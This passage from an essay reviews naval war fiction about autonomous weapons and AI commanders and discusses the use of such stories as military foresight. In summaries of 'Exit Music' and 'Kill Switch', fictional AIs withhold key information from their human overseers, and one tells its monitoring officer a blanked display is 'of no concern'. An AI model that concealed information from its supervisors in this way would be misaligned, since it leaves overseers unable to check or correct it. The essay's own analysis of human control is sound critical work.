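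Tyler Totten, a naval engineer, puts far more trust in communications in *Splash Twelve*, the third-prize story. Merchant ships carry missiles in containers, and a network aims them. On its own, the *Liberty Georgia*, one of these ships, can find only targets within reach of its close-range defences. When Chinese bombers launch twenty supersonic missiles at its convoy near the Spratly Islands, its captain hands control of his missiles to a Navy frigate, which uses them first and keeps its own in reserve.

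Totten specifies that a human aboard is "in-the-loop for every launch", but that person depends on data from the frigate and the aircraft overhead. The arrangement is close to the one in "Petrel", the 2020 story in which a pilot arms a torpedo against a target he can't see. The close-range launcher is less restricted, because the captain allows it to engage any missile coming at the ship. Later, seaplanes that have floated unnoticed for more than a day use the same network to find and destroy all twelve bombers.

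The weapons are networked and partly automated, and none is a character. The links never fail. If the Chinese had jammed them, as they do in "Security by Obsolescence", the *Georgia* could not have aimed its missiles at distant targets. Totten imagines the damage from enemy missiles in detail, down to the armoured rooms where the crews shelter, but leaves out jamming, which would be a cheaper attack.

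### The AI admiral

In *Fiction Contest Week*, Filipoff (2022) wrote that the year's stories ranged from autonomous drone swarms and privateers to "AI admirals" and undersea warfare on other moons. The title of one finalist, Ivan Villescas's "Manned Unmanned Warfare", echoes "manned-unmanned teaming", the military term for crews working alongside uncrewed craft. The AI admiral appears in the second-prize story, "Exit Music", by Ben Plotkin, who also wrote "Nautilus".

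In the version that CIMSEC published, the United States is losing a long war with China. Admiral Nishimura commands two dozen ageing warships around the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The Navy has put an AI in charge of strategy and given it a rank above hers. It plans to use her ships as bait. They will draw missile fire by attacking a fleet that is about to invade the Philippines, while submarines and swarms of small allied ships strike the fleet's escorts and drive the invaders towards waiting Marines. The AI puts the chance of stopping the invasion at 63 per cent, and Nishimura doesn't ask how likely her own crews are to survive.

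She carries out the plan. Her aircraft don't return, half her ships sink and her missiles run out. The survivors have just turned away, as planned, when the AI calls on a secure line and orders them to turn round and charge. New simulations indicate that this would confuse the enemy further and help the main attack. Nishimura questions the order, then pleads for her sailors. The AI acknowledges her concern and repeats the order.

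The captain beside her says the order is unlawful and no human would ever give it. Nishimura replies that this may be the point, because chess computers won with moves no person had thought of. She says her ships may be the queen that a player gives up just before checkmate. The captain asks whether all those lives are worth a few percentage points in a simulation.

He is wrong about humans. He has just quoted Tennyson's poem about the Light Brigade, which charged to its destruction on the orders of human officers. The AI's plan also resembles the Japanese one at Leyte Gulf in 1944, when human commanders used their own carriers as bait. Nishimura shares her name with a Japanese admiral who led his ships to destruction in that battle. An order also doesn't become unlawful just because it will probably kill the people who obey it.

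His question about the percentages is better. Suppose 5,000 sailors would otherwise get home, and the charge would kill them all but raise the chance of victory by five points. The charge would save lives overall only if defeat would lead to over 100,000 more deaths than victory. The AI may have done a sum like this, but it doesn't tell Nishimura how much the charge would improve the odds or how many sailors would die, so she can't tell whether the sacrifice is brilliant or wasteful.

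The AI is a character, although Plotkin never quotes it directly. It decides the strategy, but people still give the orders to fire and steer the ships, so Nishimura could refuse. Unfortunately for Nishimura, the communications work perfectly. If the line had gone dead a few minutes earlier, the survivors would have kept running north.

Plotkin doesn't show Nishimura's decision. He cuts from her wish that some of her sailors might get home to the citation for her medal. She and her whole command have died, and the invasion has failed. The Navy credits "her skill and vision" and leaves out the AI. According to the citation, she harassed the enemy to the end, so she probably obeyed, but the same words could describe a fleet that the Chinese caught as it fled. Even if she charged, the victory doesn't prove that the AI was right to order the charge, because by its own estimate the original plan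 would probably have worked.

### A blackout with a human in command

*Kraken!*, a 2022 finalist by Paris, leaves the fatal decision to a person. Grace, a 25-year-old junior officer, escapes from Pearl Harbor in a destroyer with a crew of thirty-five after conventional missiles and two nuclear explosions devastate Oahu. Her radio operator calls the Third Fleet twice an hour and gets no answer. Grace concludes that the country is gone and promises the crew revenge.

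Her weapons suit a ship on its own. The Navy designed one type of shell for fighting without communications. Each shell releases four AI-guided charges, and each charge holds 88 tiny robots that home in on heat and radio signals. A ten-round burst sends 3,520 robots at a single frigate. Grace's drones run their own search program and find a Chinese destroyer 72 miles away without revealing her position. She could slip away to Alaska, but she fires ten missiles and hits the destroyer, and other Chinese warships appear.

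Then the radio room receives a message that the missiles struck only Hawaii, the mainland is recovering from a cyberattack, and the fleet wants her to avoid the enemy and sail for San Diego. The operator is still shouting for her as 36 missiles close in.

Grace makes the same mistake as the submarine in "Nautilus", which treated a dead radio as evidence of war. She has better evidence, because she saw the mushroom clouds, but she has no more information about the mainland than *Nautilus* had about its headquarters. Her AI weapons work as designed, and they make the mistake easier to act on because they need nothing from headquarters. A standing order to withdraw after losing contact might have saved her crew, but it would also have let the Chinese send American warships home by jamming their radios.

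## Naval fiction since 2023 and its use as military foresight

The joint contest seems to have stopped after 2022, although the Naval Institute planned another fiction contest for 2023. In March 2023, the U.S. Coast Guard told its personnel in *ALCOAST 110/23* (2023) about an Institute fiction contest closing on 30 September. Its October notice, *ALCOAST 389/23* (2023), left fiction off the list of Institute contests, but the list gave only examples and the deadline had passed. No announcement of winners has been found. The Institute may have held the contest alone or dropped it.

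CIMSEC continued its fiction week without the Institute. Filipoff's *Fiction Week* listed fifteen stories for December 2023 and thanked the writers without ranking them. He listed eight a year later in *Annual Fiction Week Concludes on CIMSEC*, fifteen in 2025, and twelve so far in *Fiction Week 2026*, which began on 7 December. *Call for Fiction 2026* (Kerg, 2026) asked for stories of 1,500 to 3,000 words and mentioned neither prizes nor judges. Kerg, now CIMSEC's managing editor, was a finalist in 2020.

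Readers could see which of the 2022 stories a panel of novelists preferred. Since then, publication has meant only that CIMSEC's editors accepted a story, and Filipoff's lists don't give the number they rejected. The pool of writers is also fairly small. Karl Flynn and Paul Viscovich have had a story in each of the four years, and Barretta, Plotkin and Nordquist have also returned.

### Ships whose crews can leave

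Totten, who won third prize in 2022 with a story about missiles on merchant ships, has kept working on the idea. In Totten's *SAG-58*, Captain Bryan Herrera commands a group of warships in the Philippine Sea during a war with China. Herrera's frigate, the *Roark*, is stealthy and lightly armed, and its main job is to direct four other vessels, two with guns and two with missiles. All four can run with nobody aboard, but each normally has a crew of twelve to keep a person in the loop whenever a weapon fires.

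Then six Chinese bombers approach. The gun vessels are bait because they are flying decoy blimps that imitate bigger ships, so Herrera sends their crews away in boats. The *Roark*'s computer has a firing plan ready before he opens it. He studies the plan for a few moments and approves it, and the lieutenants on the missile vessels carry it out. The bombers still launch thirty-six missiles.

Herrera switches to automatic, and the computer steers and fires for the whole group while the people still aboard are "merely passengers". It launches twenty interceptors, fourteen of which hit, and uses the guns against the remaining missiles. One missile wrecks the engine room of the *Sprite*, an empty gun vessel, and its lieutenant goes back to make sure the vessel scuttles itself.

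The vessel in the story has two apparent advantages: a human approves every shot, and the crew can leave before the missiles arrive. These conflict, because the people Herrera sends to safety are the ones the Navy put aboard to approve the shots. Their absence does little harm in this battle, since the computer is shooting at missiles and no person could keep up with them. But Totten never says that automatic mode is only for defence.

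The missile ships in Totten's *Task Force Rust Bucket* sail with no crew. By this point in the war, China has learned to pick out and sink the crewed ships. In Houma, Louisiana, engineers in augmented-reality glasses walk through rusting supply vessels that have sat idle for two years. Software recognises the pumps, valves and electrical panels and orders the parts to automate them. The team leader bets that one vessel will take four days, and almost 98 hours later he watches six boxes of missiles go aboard.

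Sixteen ships leave Hawaii, and nine are still afloat south of Taiwan when two seaplanes land nearby to give them a human commander. Commander Valerie Cunningham receives an order by satellite to fire a full salvo. The lead ship's software suggests small changes to the plan, the second aircraft agrees, and she approves it. With a minute to go, a drone spots incoming missiles. The software moves to launch at once and gives her two seconds to stop it, but she lets it go ahead.

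Cunningham has already approved the salvo and the change only brings it forward, so the two seconds are less alarming than they sound. Her first approval is the weaker one, because nobody in the story mentions what the missiles will hit. She only confirms that the codes are right and sees no problem with the plan. Totten does address jamming, which he left out of "Splash Twelve". The ships communicate by laser, which is hard to jam, and find their position from the stars and known satellites when GPS fails, but the order to fire still depends on a satellite link.

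### Machines in command

*Kill Switch* (Viscovich, 2026) gives China an AI commander, ZhiZhi. She directs the missiles defending the Three Gorges Dam, which supplies her power, and Colonel Feng is there to monitor her. During an American attack, part of his screen goes dark. When he asks what has happened, she tells him that it is "of no concern" and that he should enjoy the show, and she shoots down every missile.

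In the Philippines, ZhiZhi's robots hear a Marine sneeze and kill the whole platoon. They also shell a spot nearby because they have learned where Marines like to hide a remote weapon. American computer viruses have failed against her, so the president wants to know whether an informant who helped design her can supply a kill switch.

Feng's role would satisfy a rule that a person must supervise the weapons, but he can't supervise them because what he knows about the battle comes through the machine he is watching. In 2020, Parakilas gave an autonomous boat the same problem by having its human superiors control what it could find out.

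*Ghost on the Bridge to the Future* (Wills, 2026) focuses more on why people trust such a system. A scientist demonstrates a new battle-management AI to an admiral and his staff. The system can keep fighting after its human commanders die, and it appears as a hologram so that sailors can talk to it naturally. The hologram has the face, voice and mole of an officer who was killed on her bridge fifteen years before. The admiral and one of his captains were there when she died, and the captain drops her coffee during the demonstration. A dead friend's voice might make a crew quicker to follow the software's advice, or unable to bear hearing it, regardless of whether the advice is good.

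In Lee's *In Perpetuity* (2023), the navy has rejected AI as a threat to life and runs its spaceships on the brains of dead soldiers, with their memories wiped. One of these ships recommends sending torpedoes round a moon after a retreating enemy. Its human controller orders it to give chase and threatens to scrap it when it objects. The ship sails into an ambush, and the damage restores the memories of the sergeant whose brain runs it. The engineers had wanted a mind that could solve problems and never disobey, and the navy loses two ships because this one follows the order.

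### What the stories are for, and who uses them

*Proceedings* has also continued to publish fiction. In March 2026 it ran "How a Pacific War Could Be Lost in the Atlantic", a piece of useful fiction by Cole and Singer written as a look back at a war with China. According to Small Wars Journal's *Could a Pacific War Be Lost in the Atlantic?* (2026), in the story China spends decades building influence in Africa and Latin America. When war comes, ports and airbases are closed to American forces, and at least 150 ships in the Atlantic might be working for the enemy. Some of the worst damage comes from ships dragging their anchors across undersea cables, as had already happened in the Baltic before the story appeared.

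One argument for such stories is that an officer who would put off a long concept paper may well finish a 3,000-word story. Useful Fiction describes its business as using "the power of story to carry across real world lessons". Fiction writers also have to settle details that can stay vague in a report. Totten had to decide how many people were on each vessel, what they did there and when they got off. Readers can see in those details the conflict between protecting the crew and keeping a human in the loop, whether or not he meant to show it.

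It is harder to establish whether military planners do notice such fiction. When Defense One (2026) announced a monthly column by Singer and Cole, it said the column grew out of their work with military organisations "that use short stories and narrative". That announcement was promoting the column, so commissions and official publication are better evidence. Cole and Singer wrote *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026), about a near-future special forces mission, in support of US Special Operations Command. The press of the Joint Special Operations University published it with a note that the views were the authors' own. The Australian Army's *Autonomous Gauntlet* (2026) has a foreword by Major General Ana Duncan, the head of its Forces Command, who recommends the story to her soldiers.

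So armed forces do want fiction of this kind, but neither book came out of a contest, and publishing a story doesn't show that it changed any plans. No syllabus, professional reading list, wargame report or official study that uses a story from the joint contest has come to light. Singer could imagine instructors teaching from the 2016 winner, which is about the closest evidence on record. Some use would leave no trace, such as officers arguing about "Petrel" over dinner.

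The US Army's Mad Scientist team, which studies future warfare, held a science-fiction contest in 2019 "to glean insights" about fighting a near-peer competitor in 2030. The contest drew 77 entries from inside and outside the Defense Department, according to the introduction to a semi-finalist's story, Negron's *Ragnarok* (2019). The joint contest drew 122 the next year.

For that purpose, a new idea matters more than polished writing, but the joint contest's judges were choosing on the quality of the writing. The rejected entries would also be useful. If 70 of the 77 writers had assumed that satellites would keep working, the Army would have learned something about how its own people think, regardless of the quality of the plots. The introduction doesn't cover what the Mad Scientist team actually learned from the entries.

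### Two plots against events

The best-documented test of "Security by Obsolescence" is what has happened to real Reapers. Schmitt's invasion force hidden in car carriers was hardly a prediction, because Chinese forces had already used civilian ferries in landing exercises in 2020 and 2021. *Chinese Ferry Tales* (2021), J. Michael Dahm's study for the US Naval War College, describes those exercises.

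Schmitt was right that a Reaper's satellite link is its weak point. Jamming became so heavy in Ukraine that both sides began flying small drones controlled through long spools of optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. But fibre can't connect an aircraft to a pilot thousands of miles away.

His ending, in which a live video stream turns the Chinese back, is less convincing. In March 2023 Russian fighters harassed a Reaper over the Black Sea, and one hit its propeller, forcing the American crew to bring it down in the water. The United States released the aircraft's video two days later, and Russia's defence minister promptly gave the pilots awards. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody was aboard the Reaper, and firing on fishermen would have looked much worse. Still, the Russian pilots harassed the aircraft even though they could see that they were flying next to a camera.

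Totten's converted supply ships also had a precedent in *Ranger* and *Nomad*, two uncrewed test ships that the Pentagon had already converted from commercial offshore vessels. In 2021 *Ranger* fired a missile from a launcher on its deck. Totten is a naval engineer who works on autonomous surface vessels. When his fiction resembles the Navy's plans, the most likely reason is that he knows their technical background, which he could also have explained in an article.

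The fleets he describes were still some way off in 2026. The Cipher Brief reports that the Navy uses *Mariner*, a medium-sized prototype delivered in 2023, to test craft and tactics. It also reports that the Navy has accepted one category of uncrewed surface vessel for service. *AI and Autonomy are Transforming the Maritime World* (Davis, March 2026) still said that autonomous ships "could augment the fleet".

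Two months later Small Wars Journal (2026) described an exercise in which the retired frigate *Simpson* became the first American warship sunk by an autonomous system. Shipboard computers sorted images of more than twenty classes of vessel. The exercise also showed that ships carrying uncrewed craft had no staff assigned to coordinate them. Totten's tenders and frigates handle their robots smoothly, but he never explains who coordinates them. A story could have brought out this organisational gap before the exercise did.

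### The trouble with vivid detail

Kerg invites writers to "carve realistic detail into visions of future conflict". Detail makes a story worth reading, but it also makes a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail can only lower its probability.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the summer of 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

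The two figures can't both be right. Every future in which both events happen includes the suspension of relations, so the pair can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Plots mostly work by supplying reasons for events, and the invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a reason for it.

"Security by Obsolescence" depends on at least six things going as Schmitt describes. The Chinese must choose to jam the aircraft, they must have forgotten the old satellites, the Reaper must still be able to use them, the video must get out, the fishing boats must arrive in time, and the Chinese commander must decide to turn back. Suppose each of these is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six happening is then only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). A reader who has just seen them all happen in the story will probably overestimate that chance.

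In her foreword, Duncan gives the usual reply that the story is "not a prediction" but "an invitation to imagine". She writes that it has served its purpose if it leads even one team to think differently about its readiness. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, but they objected to using them to judge probabilities.

The reply works for a seminar that analyses a story. It is weaker for a story whose sponsors want to "drive change", as Useful Fiction does. A navy that buys decoys or mines after reading about one war has less money to prepare for others, so it has in effect judged that war more likely, even if nobody assigned it a probability. A disclaimer in the foreword also doesn't stop the story's details from influencing readers.

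Repetition across a collection may also make a scenario seem more probable. The notes for *CIMSEC Fiction Week with Ian Brown*, an episode of the Sea Control podcast made before the joint contest, mention the stories' "obsessive focus on China". Totten, Viscovich, Wills, Cole and Singer all write about war with China. A dozen stories about that war don't make it any more probable than one does, though it may well be the war the US Navy most needs to think about.

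Critics have also complained about what writers blame for defeat. In May 2018 *Proceedings* published a fictional history of a Pacific war that the United States loses in 2025. *How The US Lost The Pacific* (2018), a review in Task & Purpose, said the story read like "a laundry list of complaints" and put too much of the blame outside the Navy. For instance, the story counted a bribery scandal among the causes of defeat because the Navy had lost experienced officers over it, while the reviewer thought the scandal was a symptom of deeper problems. A fictional war can't settle that disagreement, because the writer decides what causes the defeat.

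*Hard Power*, published on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, did respond to the story, however. In it, a retired Marine writes to his commandant in November 2027 about the same imaginary war, but this time the United States has won the first round. He gives much of the credit to statesmen and strategists. In reality, 2025 passed without either war. But the two versions contradict each other, so a reader who has to choose between them must ask which steps are realistic, a question that is easy to forget when there is only one ending.
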